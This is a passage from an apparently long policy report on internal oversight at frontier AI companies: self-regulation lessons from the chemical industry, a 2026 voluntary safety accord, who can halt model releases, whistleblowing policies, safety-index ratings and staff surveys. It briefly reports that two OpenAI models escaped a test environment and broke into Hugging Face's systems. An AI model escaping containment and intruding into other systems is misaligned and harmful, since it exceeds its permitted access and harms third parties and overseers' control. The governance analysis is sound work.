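Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, a cautious method because it uses only companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox also warn that members may have reported emissions more carefully, which would have made them appear to pollute more, but neither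 method showed that joining helped.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A member could therefore have cited its own falling emissions as proof that Responsible Care worked, even though companies outside the programme were improving at least as fast.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%, or roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A companion study by the same researchers estimated that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

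Harms from AI may divide in a similar way. A developer has a strong reason of its own to prevent the theft of its model weights, because they are a valuable asset. If a customer uses the model to attack a hospital's network, most of the damage falls on other people. If the chemical industry's record is a guide, a voluntary code would do more to prevent the theft than the attack.

Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, as Basta describes in a trade magazine. King and Lenox had concluded that a code of this kind probably needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties, as the NRC could on nuclear operators.

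Laws that require internal planning have a somewhat better record. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 American states that made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, though factories generally did not have to carry out their plans. In a comparison of about 31,000 plants, toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants covered by these laws than at other plants, but the effect disappeared after about six years. Managers may have made the cheap improvements first, then had little left that they were willing to pay for.

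States that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, and the factories reported their own emissions. Still, this study and King and Lenox's used the same government database over a similar period, and only the legal requirement seems to have reduced pollution. SB 53 goes further than these state laws by requiring large developers to carry out their plans.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested the role of enforcement more directly. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations and take steps to prevent more. Short and Toffel used records from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act to examine which of the plants that promised to regulate themselves did so.

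Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the plants had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. A possible explanation for both results is that a company that volunteers under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while regular inspections give every company a reason to keep its promise.

Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. An earlier paper by the same researchers, summarised in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, also found that self-policing helped companies with good records but was unlikely to help those with a history of violations.

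### Complement, replacement or neither

Internal arrangements seem to work best as a complement to enforcement. Short and Toffel provide the strongest evidence, because they compared companies that had made the same kind of promise under different degrees of official scrutiny. The early Responsible Care programme comes closest to a test of internal arrangements as a replacement for enforcement, although chemical companies still had to obey environmental law, and it failed on pollution. Wells Fargo shows that internal arrangements can neither complement nor replace enforcement for years if managers and regulators both address the symptoms rather than the causes.

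Frontier developers in the United States don't yet face the close scrutiny that made self-policing more reliable in Short and Toffel's study. The European AI Office has stronger powers to check on developers. If the pattern carries over, they should keep their promises more reliably where the Office is checking.

Almost all of this evidence also concerns conduct that was illegal or that a regulator was already measuring, so it is a poor guide to the engineer's case, in which the hazard may be lawful and a delay would be expensive. The fall in chemical accidents is the best reason to expect internal arrangements to help in that case, and it probably depended on the companies themselves having a lot to lose from an accident.

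## What AI companies' policies and outside ratings show

At the White House on 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety code, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care code in its first decade, the accord carries no penalties, but it calls for outside auditors, which early Responsible Care did not.

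*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, and should make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure problems get fixed.

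The signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In the 1980s, American military contractors' ethics code held off regulators for a while and then became a prototype for official guidelines. It is too early to know whether the Accord will delay regulation, shape it, or both.

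### Four layers and three lines

Many large companies, especially banks, already divide this work using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors maintains. The people who run a product also run its controls. Risk or compliance specialists advise and monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check the work of both groups.

In the engineer's case, the product team would run the network-intrusion test, and a risk officer would ask before Thursday why a three-week-old result should count. The auditors would probably not look into it until months later.

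The Accord provides for the product team's controls and something close to internal audit, but Mascellino's account describes no equivalent of the risk officer. A company could therefore have all four layers and still let the launch manager decide alone on Thursday, and the board committee would learn of the decision in the next quarterly report. The European Code of Practice is better on this point because it asks for a risk executive who does not also run research or products.

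Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has made the best-known case for internal audit at frontier developers. He argues that auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than management would, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also concedes that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is probably the hardest for AI companies, because few people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was good, and most of them already work for the companies or test models for them.

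### Who can stop a release

All five signatories that develop frontier models have published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises who makes which decisions under each, as of 3 June 2026, almost four months before the Accord.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who advises or checks | Role of the board | Audits in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
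| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Its safety committee can reverse a decision | Outside audits of security controls |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, who has the last word | The same officer | Learns of decisions afterwards, but must approve some in advance | Yearly outside review of procedure |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body | Several internal councils | No committee named | None |
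| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | General oversight, with no stated power over releases | None |
| xAI | Not stated | "Risk owners" | No oversight body named | None |

OpenAI has the clearest chain of command. Its Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, reviews a model's test results and safeguards and advises leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough. Leadership can reject the advice, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse that decision. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. That should give its members some distance from investors, although the Foundation held shares worth about $130 billion after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

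The power to reverse a decision is useful only if the committee hears about the disagreement in time, which in the engineer's case means within two days. OpenAI lets employees read summaries of the Advisory Group's results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits, so staff could in principle notice when leadership had ignored a recommendation.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Advisory Group. That would strengthen the group, but it would also give the final decision to staff who don't answer to shareholders or the public. The drug companies Braithwaite described might be a better model, because their presidents could overrule quality control only in writing. If OpenAI's leadership had to send every such override to the board committee before a launch, the committee would always know about it in time to use its power.

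At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, based on risk assessments. The chief executive makes the final decision on whether an assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They then send their decision, the risk report behind it and other staff's feedback to the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Future of Life Institute could not tell whether either body can veto the decision.

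The Trust's main power is to choose and remove a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. Its five members have no financial stake in the company, and they choose new members in consultation with it. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement, so the Trust's independence partly depends on the investors it is meant to restrain. Directors it chose may press the chief executive harder about a particular release, but the framework gives the Trust no general right to stop one.

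As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report when a major part of Anthropic's justification for a decision is that its model adds little to the risk competitors create anyway. This is a sensible place for the strongest check, because a company that is falling behind will find the argument tempting, and any competitor could also use it.

Besides approving releases, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the company's framework, decides what it means in unclear cases, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports of violations. Under the three lines model, a person who approves launches is part of the decision and should not also be its main independent check. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending reports about the officer's own conduct to a board member.

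Meta concentrates release decisions even more. Its Chief AI Officer approves releases and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out the risk assessment. The Chief AI Officer is also responsible for giving the director enough staff, money and computing power. A director who opposed a release that the Chief AI Officer wanted would therefore be arguing with a boss who controls the budget. Meta's board oversees compliance in general, but the company's framework doesn't give it any specific power over releases. A separate internal governance function periodically reviews risk practices.

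The other two companies are vaguer. Google DeepMind requires approval from the "appropriate" governance function before an external release and names several councils that might be involved, including its AGI Safety Council. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which council could halt a release if executives disagreed. xAI ties releases to benchmark scores, but it doesn't name a decision-maker and says a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals. An xAI engineer with an out-of-date test result could not learn from the company's framework whom to tell.

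A company may have internal oversight that its safety framework doesn't mention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, must have an audit committee because it is listed on the stock market, but its safety framework names no board committee. Outsiders can't tell whether the audit committee ever reviews the safety of AI models or only the accounts.

### Auditors and testers

Internal audit is the hardest layer of the Accord to find in these documents. The Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The audits it lists for OpenAI and Anthropic are narrow and done by outsiders. OpenAI's cover the security controls on its most capable models. Anthropic promises to commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its framework's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. That review could catch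 the engineer's old test if the framework required a new one, but it would not assess whether the test was too easy.

All the companies except xAI told the Institute about outside testers who had examined a recent model before release. OpenAI's list for GPT-5.5 included one American and one British government institute and several private organisations. These testers are valuable, but they try to find out what a model can do, whereas an auditor finds out whether the company would have noticed a problem and acted on it. Testers who find nothing wrong with a model may never learn that the company ran its own test on the wrong version.

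Outside testing can also come late. OpenAI disclosed that some of it finished only after the models had been widely used inside the company. The American state laws allow this, but it means those models had only internal checks until then.

The Accord could change this, since Google, Meta and xAI have now promised internal checks, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Regardless of the Accord, Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers starting in 2028. The Accord's requirements go furthest beyond American law on internal audit, so whether companies keep that promise is most worth tracking.

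### What OpenAI does with a report

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after a dispute over exit agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dates from 12 January 2026. Staff can report concerns anonymously through a hotline, the Integrity Line, by phone or in writing, and the company can reply with questions without learning who they are.

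OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also forbade staff to try to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 version has no such ban, but says the company can't see the technical data that would identify a reporter. That protects reporters less than it may seem, because if only three people knew about the old test, the launch manager could make a good guess without that data.

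What happens next depends on how OpenAI classifies the report. One category is misconduct, which includes breaking the law and intentionally breaking the company's AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews people, and takes the findings to the "appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. In some types of case, including retaliation, the company may check in with them again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

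The other category is AI safety concerns, such as unsafe model behaviour or a gap in the launch process. For these, Compliance staff consult experts and ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is the case, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the reporter when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

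The difference makes sense because compliance staff can find out whether someone falsified an expense claim but cannot judge whether a model is dangerous. The weakness is that the review checks who made a decision and what they knew, not whether they were right. A launch manager who heard the engineer out and went ahead anyway would probably pass.

The line between safety concerns and misconduct is also blurred. Loading the wrong file by accident would be a safety concern. If the manager then knowingly ignored a company rule on retesting, that would be misconduct and lead to an investigation. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under that law. If OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to meet this requirement, breaking it is also illegal, which makes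 it misconduct. The engineer would be wise to describe her report as both.

Reports may not reach the board. OpenAI writes in its new policy that it "may" notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. The 2024 version described a process for sending certain categories of concern directly to that committee, which sounds firmer, but the new version adds the safety committee as a possible recipient.

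OpenAI's staff can go to regulators, Congress or the California attorney general without telling the company first, but they are less free to talk to a journalist or an outside evaluator. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) explains that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason. A company can reasonably protect its methods and model weights, but the results of an unpublished safety test could also count as a trade secret.

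OpenAI's policy protects former employees least. It covers employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services to OpenAI, but it mentions people who have left only in an appendix for the European Union. Outside the EU, people who leave OpenAI still have a duty of confidentiality but lose the policy's promise of protection and have to rely on the law alone. The promise does cover contractors, although OpenAI asks them to report to their own employer first if the matter is not urgent and doesn't involve OpenAI's employees.

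The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to report risks at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and finds that it fully or partly meets 8 of 13 recommendations AIWI had made. AIWI had discussed these recommendations with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy, so it's unclear how many of the changes were due to outside pressure. The policy still lacks, among other things, a way to appeal, evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and any measure of whether the system works.

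AIWI also found that the policy doesn't mention several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly briefings for directors. OpenAI must provide these even if its policy leaves them out. But the policy also goes beyond the law by letting anyone who works for OpenAI use the Integrity Line, not only the employees SB 53 covers.

### Anthropic's policy and the unpublished ones

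Anthropic was slower to publish. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, collected in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it said its policy was not public and that it expected to share more soon. It has since released a policy on reporting violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and updated that reporting policy in early 2026. It has not published a broader internal policy that covers violations of the law and of other company rules.

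Anthropic's public policy covers less than OpenAI's, but it gives employees a better choice of whom to tell about a breach of the safety framework. Staff can report, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. They can also ask informally whether something would count as a violation, so the engineer could find out whether a three-week-old test breaks the rules before she accuses anyone.

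Anthropic also does more for people who have left. It told the Future of Life Institute that its protections cover former employees and contractors, and it has promised that agreements not to criticise the company will not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. However, the Institute found no deadlines for acknowledging a report or giving feedback.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the Institute that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. If it works that way, those staff would have real independence. But OpenAI's published policy doesn't mention such a power, and it includes a step in which the investigator agrees the outcome with a manager, which seems to suggest less independence.

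Google, Meta and xAI have not published a full policy. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation, and the company described its internal rules in answer to the Institute's questions. xAI's framework contains little more than a statement that employees can alert government agencies to imminent threats to public safety.

Meta is writing a new procedure for reports that it has broken its own safety framework or that its AI poses a catastrophic danger. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This is a serious flaw, because a complaint that the Chief AI Officer released a model in breach of the framework would go to that same officer. Meta could fix this by adding one sentence to the procedure that sends such complaints to a board director, as Anthropic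 does with reports about its own officer.

AIWI argues that when companies keep their policies secret, nobody can assess whether insiders can rely on them. It is campaigning for what its founder, Karl Koch, calls "Level 2 transparency". Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* explains that a company at this level publishes its policy, how often people use the internal channels, and how their cases end. One AI company, which Koch did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a legal letter demanding that it stop.

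The Future of Life Institute uses a similar scale, from no transparency, through fragments of a policy, to a full policy with figures on outcomes. It names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the companies that publish yearly statistics. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies, but neither has published how many safety concerns it received or what it did about them.

### How the ratings work

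For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The Institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic received the highest, a C+.

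A separate assessment scored reporting policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company promises feedback within three months.

| Company | Overall score (A = 4.0) | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Reporting policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | 5.4 |
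| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 1.0 |

The small differences in the last column mean very little, but the large differences are probably real. A company that can't or won't name the person who decides on a release deserves a lower grade than one that can.

The Institute gave OpenAI 0 on whether staff can report anonymously and still exchange messages with investigators, although the policy it was scoring describes exactly such a system. A 10 on that item would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google and almost level with Anthropic. The Institute also gave Anthropic 0 on having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, although it notes elsewhere that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to a board member. These look like mistakes rather than bias, and they affected both leading companies.

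The Institute also gives 0 points wherever it has no information. All five companies except Meta got 0 on every item about running and checking the reporting system, such as training staff and measuring results. They may do none of these things or may not disclose them. These two possibilities are almost equally bad for someone deciding whether to trust a hotline, but they call for different remedies.

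This method also gave Google a higher score than OpenAI, even though Google has published no full policy, because Google gave generous answers to a questionnaire. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. OpenAI's public policy is more useful to employees, who can hold the company to it, than questionnaire answers that few of Google's employees will have seen.

The Institute is not neutral either. It campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and one of its 37 headings covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That heading is in the information-sharing area, so it doesn't affect the governance grades. But it does affect the overall score, which is a reason to look at the areas separately.

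AIWI and the Institute both found that these policies are weakest on what happens after an employee reports a concern, including who investigates, whether there is an appeal, and whether anyone measures the results. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIWI helped the Institute with its research and used the Institute's survey data in its own review of OpenAI. But the policy texts do support their finding. OpenAI devotes a lot of its policy to how to raise a concern and very little to what an employee can do if the answer is unsatisfactory.

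The index also includes evidence of how companies have treated staff who spoke up, and reviewers saw a gap between policy and practice. Meta's reporting policy scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no publicly reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers gave them credit for this, while others felt there was nothing to evaluate. Both views are defensible because a lack of reported cases, like a lack of hotline calls, is ambiguous.

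### Ninety per cent for speaking up

In a December 2025 study of companies' safety frameworks, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received 90% for its speak-up culture and 0% for its risk culture. The scores make sense as ratings of G42's framework document, though it is hard to believe that its staff are extremely willing to report hazards in a company with no concern for risk. The framework earned the 90% by naming a mechanism for reporting concerns, and it presumably contains nothing that the researchers could count as evidence of a risk culture.

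That clause still has some value because it shows that G42 has accepted a duty. An employee who raises a concern can quote it to a reluctant manager, and then has to show only that the clause applies, not that the concern is important. In California, the law may also support the employee.

Whether a promise by Anthropic is legally binding may depend on which document contains it. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its duties under Californian and European law. If the compliance framework is the document that SB 53 makes binding, a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal force. Anthropic's own reporting policy would then be the main way to hold the company to it.

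A clause that sets up a reporting mechanism doesn't show whether anyone uses it. Suppose two companies have the same mechanism in their frameworks. At one, staff report 60% of the hazards they notice and managers act on half of those reports, so the company deals with 30% of the hazards. At the other, staff report 10% and managers act on a tenth of those, so the company deals with 1%. A researcher scoring speak-up culture from the frameworks alone would have to give both companies the same score.

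Large developers in California should already have some of the missing numbers from their quarterly briefings to directors, and they could publish the totals without identifying anyone. The Future of Life Institute suggests another test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it gathered on how each company treats critics includes lawsuits, leaks and dismissals, but no such survey.

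## What surveys and interviews of AI lab staff show

Nobody appears to have published a survey that could settle whether staff at frontier developers feel able to raise safety concerns. The public evidence consists of a poll reported in the trade press, a nonprofit's conversations with insiders, an open letter and reporting by a few journalists. Nearly all of it comes from people who chose to speak, so it reveals little about how many others keep quiet.

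### The 82% figure

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept a safety, capability or accuracy concern to themselves in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked for their reasons, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity, the company shares that make up much of the pay at many AI firms.

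This is a press report and should carry little weight as evidence about frontier developers. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people adding a chatbot to a shopping site. Nobody can interpret the percentage without knowing how many people answered, how the agency found them and what it asked.

Even in paraphrase, the question looks very broad. Someone who privately doubted the accuracy figures in a sales presentation would count the same as someone who kept quiet about a dangerous test result. It also seems to ask whether people had *ever* stayed silent, which is a poor measure of how often they do. A result of 82% could come from a fairly healthy workplace or an unhealthy one. If every worker has had ten concerns and has an 84% chance of raising each one, about 82% will have kept quiet at least once. If they have had only two concerns each, the same result would mean that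 they raise just 42% of them.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers a lot. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question specifically mentioned humanity losing control of advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first.

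HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten ordinary employees told Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, that they did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally. This is much lower than 82%, but the gap doesn't show that AI companies have worse cultures, because these employees use AI rather than build it, and feeling unsafe now is different from having once kept quiet.

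### What insiders told AIWI

In 2025, AIWI concluded from interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One interviewee said they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". If the policy is unpublished and a manager is suspicious, asking how to report a concern may suggest that the employee has one.

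Another insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The law is least useful against such consequences because they are harder to prove than a dismissal, which is documented. An engineer who stops getting invited to planning meetings, for example, may never be able to show that her report was the reason.

AIWI reported impressions rather than counts, so "many" could mean five people out of eight or fifty out of eighty. Employees who agree to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers are also more likely than their colleagues to have had a bad experience. Still, AIWI said its conversations had left it with a reasonable impression of at least one company's system, so it was not simply collecting complaints. The interviews took place before SB 53 required large developers to run an anonymous channel. At the time, OpenAI was the only one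 of the six companies AIWI was tracking that had published its policy. Staff may know more about their channels now, but it is unclear whether they trust them more.

AIWI also runs an anonymous survey that it developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, which channels they could use and how companies evaluate those concerns. They cover much more of the reporting process than a question about silence in meetings does. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

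The survey's main difficulty is verifying that respondents are insiders while keeping them anonymous. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and AIWI says it does not record IP addresses. To screen out outsiders, it recruits through particular channels, asks about trivial details that only an insider would know, and removes contradictory responses. A determined impostor could perhaps still get through, and a wary engineer might be put off, especially if she notices that AIWI promises on the survey page to collect no metadata but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

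AIWI also promises not to rank companies, so that nobody helps or hurts their employer by answering, which removes one reason to lie. The promise probably also means readers of the eventual report won't learn which companies frighten their staff.

### Who chooses to answer

A bigger problem for any voluntary survey about fear is that fear may affect who answers it. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff (30%) are afraid to speak up, and everyone who answers the survey is honest.

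| Fearful staff who answer | Other staff who answer | Total answers | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (120 people) | 20% (140 people) | 260 | 46% afraid |
| 10% (30 people) | 20% (140 people) | 170 | 18% afraid |
| 80% (240 people) | 90% (630 people) | 870 | 28% afraid |

In the first row, frightened people are more willing to answer because the survey gives them a safe place to say they are afraid, so the company looks much worse than it is. In the second, they suspect that someone will trace their answers, so fewer of them respond and the company looks much better than it is. A reader who saw only the 46% or the 18% could not tell whether the survey made the company look worse or better than it is. The third row is close to the truth because nearly everyone answers, even though frightened people are still less likely to.

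The direction of the error probably depends on who runs the survey. A nonprofit for whistleblowers is likely to attract people with grievances, so its survey may overstate fear, while a survey from the personnel department is likely to understate it.

People who do answer may not be frank either. In a field study at a global management consulting firm (Levin, 2026, *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*), staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, the employee rated a theme favourably and then voiced a substantive concern about it. Even in conversation, employees softened their criticism and avoided assigning blame. The study covered one firm that doesn't build frontier models, but it is a good reason to be careful with high scores. For example, an engineer who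 ticks "agree" next to "I can raise safety concerns" could mean only small ones.

### A letter that chief executives signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work. The software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

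The timing probably helped. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

The open letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought the wording was deliberately mild so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. That made the letter effective, but it also limits what anyone can infer from it, because an employee could sign without contradicting a manager.

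Mowshowitz also quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by the evening of the first day. These rates depend on more than courage. Some people disagreed with the letter or hadn't yet heard of it, and it was surely easier to sign at a company whose chief executive had done so. Google's staff may also have had less freedom to speak. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say in public.

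Nearly a quarter of the letter's signatories were anonymous, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI. The count was 267 of 1,134 in a copy of the list that a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved on the day of publication. If people wouldn't put their names to a letter that their own leaders supported, they would presumably be even more reluctant to criticise those leaders openly. But they may have feared something other than their employer, such as online abuse.

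The letter is good evidence that many insiders worry about the speed of AI progress and will say so in a large group with their bosses' approval. The engineer with the three-week-old test, however, would be alone, telling a manager something the manager did not want to hear.

*Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence about whether staff are heard. It got attention outside the companies, and a congressman backed it within a week (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). But it contained no request that management could refuse, so OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without changing any launch dates. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, by contrast, current and former staff asked companies for better ways to raise concerns.

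### What employees told Axios

Employees were much blunter when speaking anonymously to a reporter. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

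In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

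Two dozen people is a very small sample for a survey, although it is a lot for a news story. By the LinkedIn figures, the two companies have about 16,000 employees combined, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Reporters also look for people with something to say, and employees who think everything is fine have little reason to respond. The word "many" therefore can't be turned into a percentage. The story does fit earlier reporting. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government that had found significant safety concerns among workers at leading labs.

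The Axios story is more encouraging than it sounds about staff's willingness to speak up, since it describes colleagues arguing about whether to release a model or train the next one. The sources' complaint was about whether executives act on what they hear. But an executive can listen carefully to an objection and still reject it, and to the person who raised it, this may look the same as being out of touch.

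The companies' replies don't settle whether staff are heard. Anthropic's delay is a real example of caution that presumably put the company at some disadvantage. But to show that staff were heard, Anthropic would need to explain who asked for the delay, who opposed it and how the company decided. The same question applies to OpenAI's new requirements.

### What a sound survey would need

A better survey would start with a full list of staff, including the contractors and researchers whom SB 53 doesn't clearly protect. Each person would get a single-use link, which would prevent repeat answers and let the organisers calculate the response rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell a result like the one in the third row of the table from one like the first. Only the company has such a list, so it would have to cooperate.

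A lab should have an independent host, such as a university, run the survey. The host could keep individual answers from managers and withhold results for any team so small that colleagues could guess who said what. It would also need the right to publish the results, which may otherwise stay hidden until someone leaks them, as happened with Boeing's 2016 survey.

Repeating the survey would help detect changes in fear even if frightened people kept avoiding it. In the second row of the table, 30% of staff are afraid but the survey shows 18%. If true fear rose to 45% and people's habits of answering stayed the same, the next survey would show 29%, which is also too low but clearly higher than before. A company could compare results from before and after a shock, such as OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired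 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI disputes this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The comparison would be less reliable if the shock also changed who was willing to answer.

The results should be listed by company name. An industry average of 70% of staff feeling able to raise safety concerns could come from one developer at 90% and another of the same size at 50%. Job seekers need the separate figures to compare employers, and regulators need them to decide which companies to examine.

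The staff survey that the Future of Life Institute proposed covers only whether people would speak up. A better survey would also cover whether staff noticed a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, whether anyone replied and whether anything changed. The answers would give rough estimates of how often noticed problems are reported and how often reports lead to change, but not of how often hazards go unnoticed. Companies that signed the European Code may already survey their staff about raising concerns, and they could add these questions and publish the answers.

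## Cases of AI lab staff who objected, resigned or were dismissed

No one has yet run a survey like that, so most of what outsiders know about dissent at frontier developers comes from people who have left. These cases provide more detail than survey percentages would. But most of the well-known ones come from OpenAI, and most involve objections that failed, partly because of how such stories become public.

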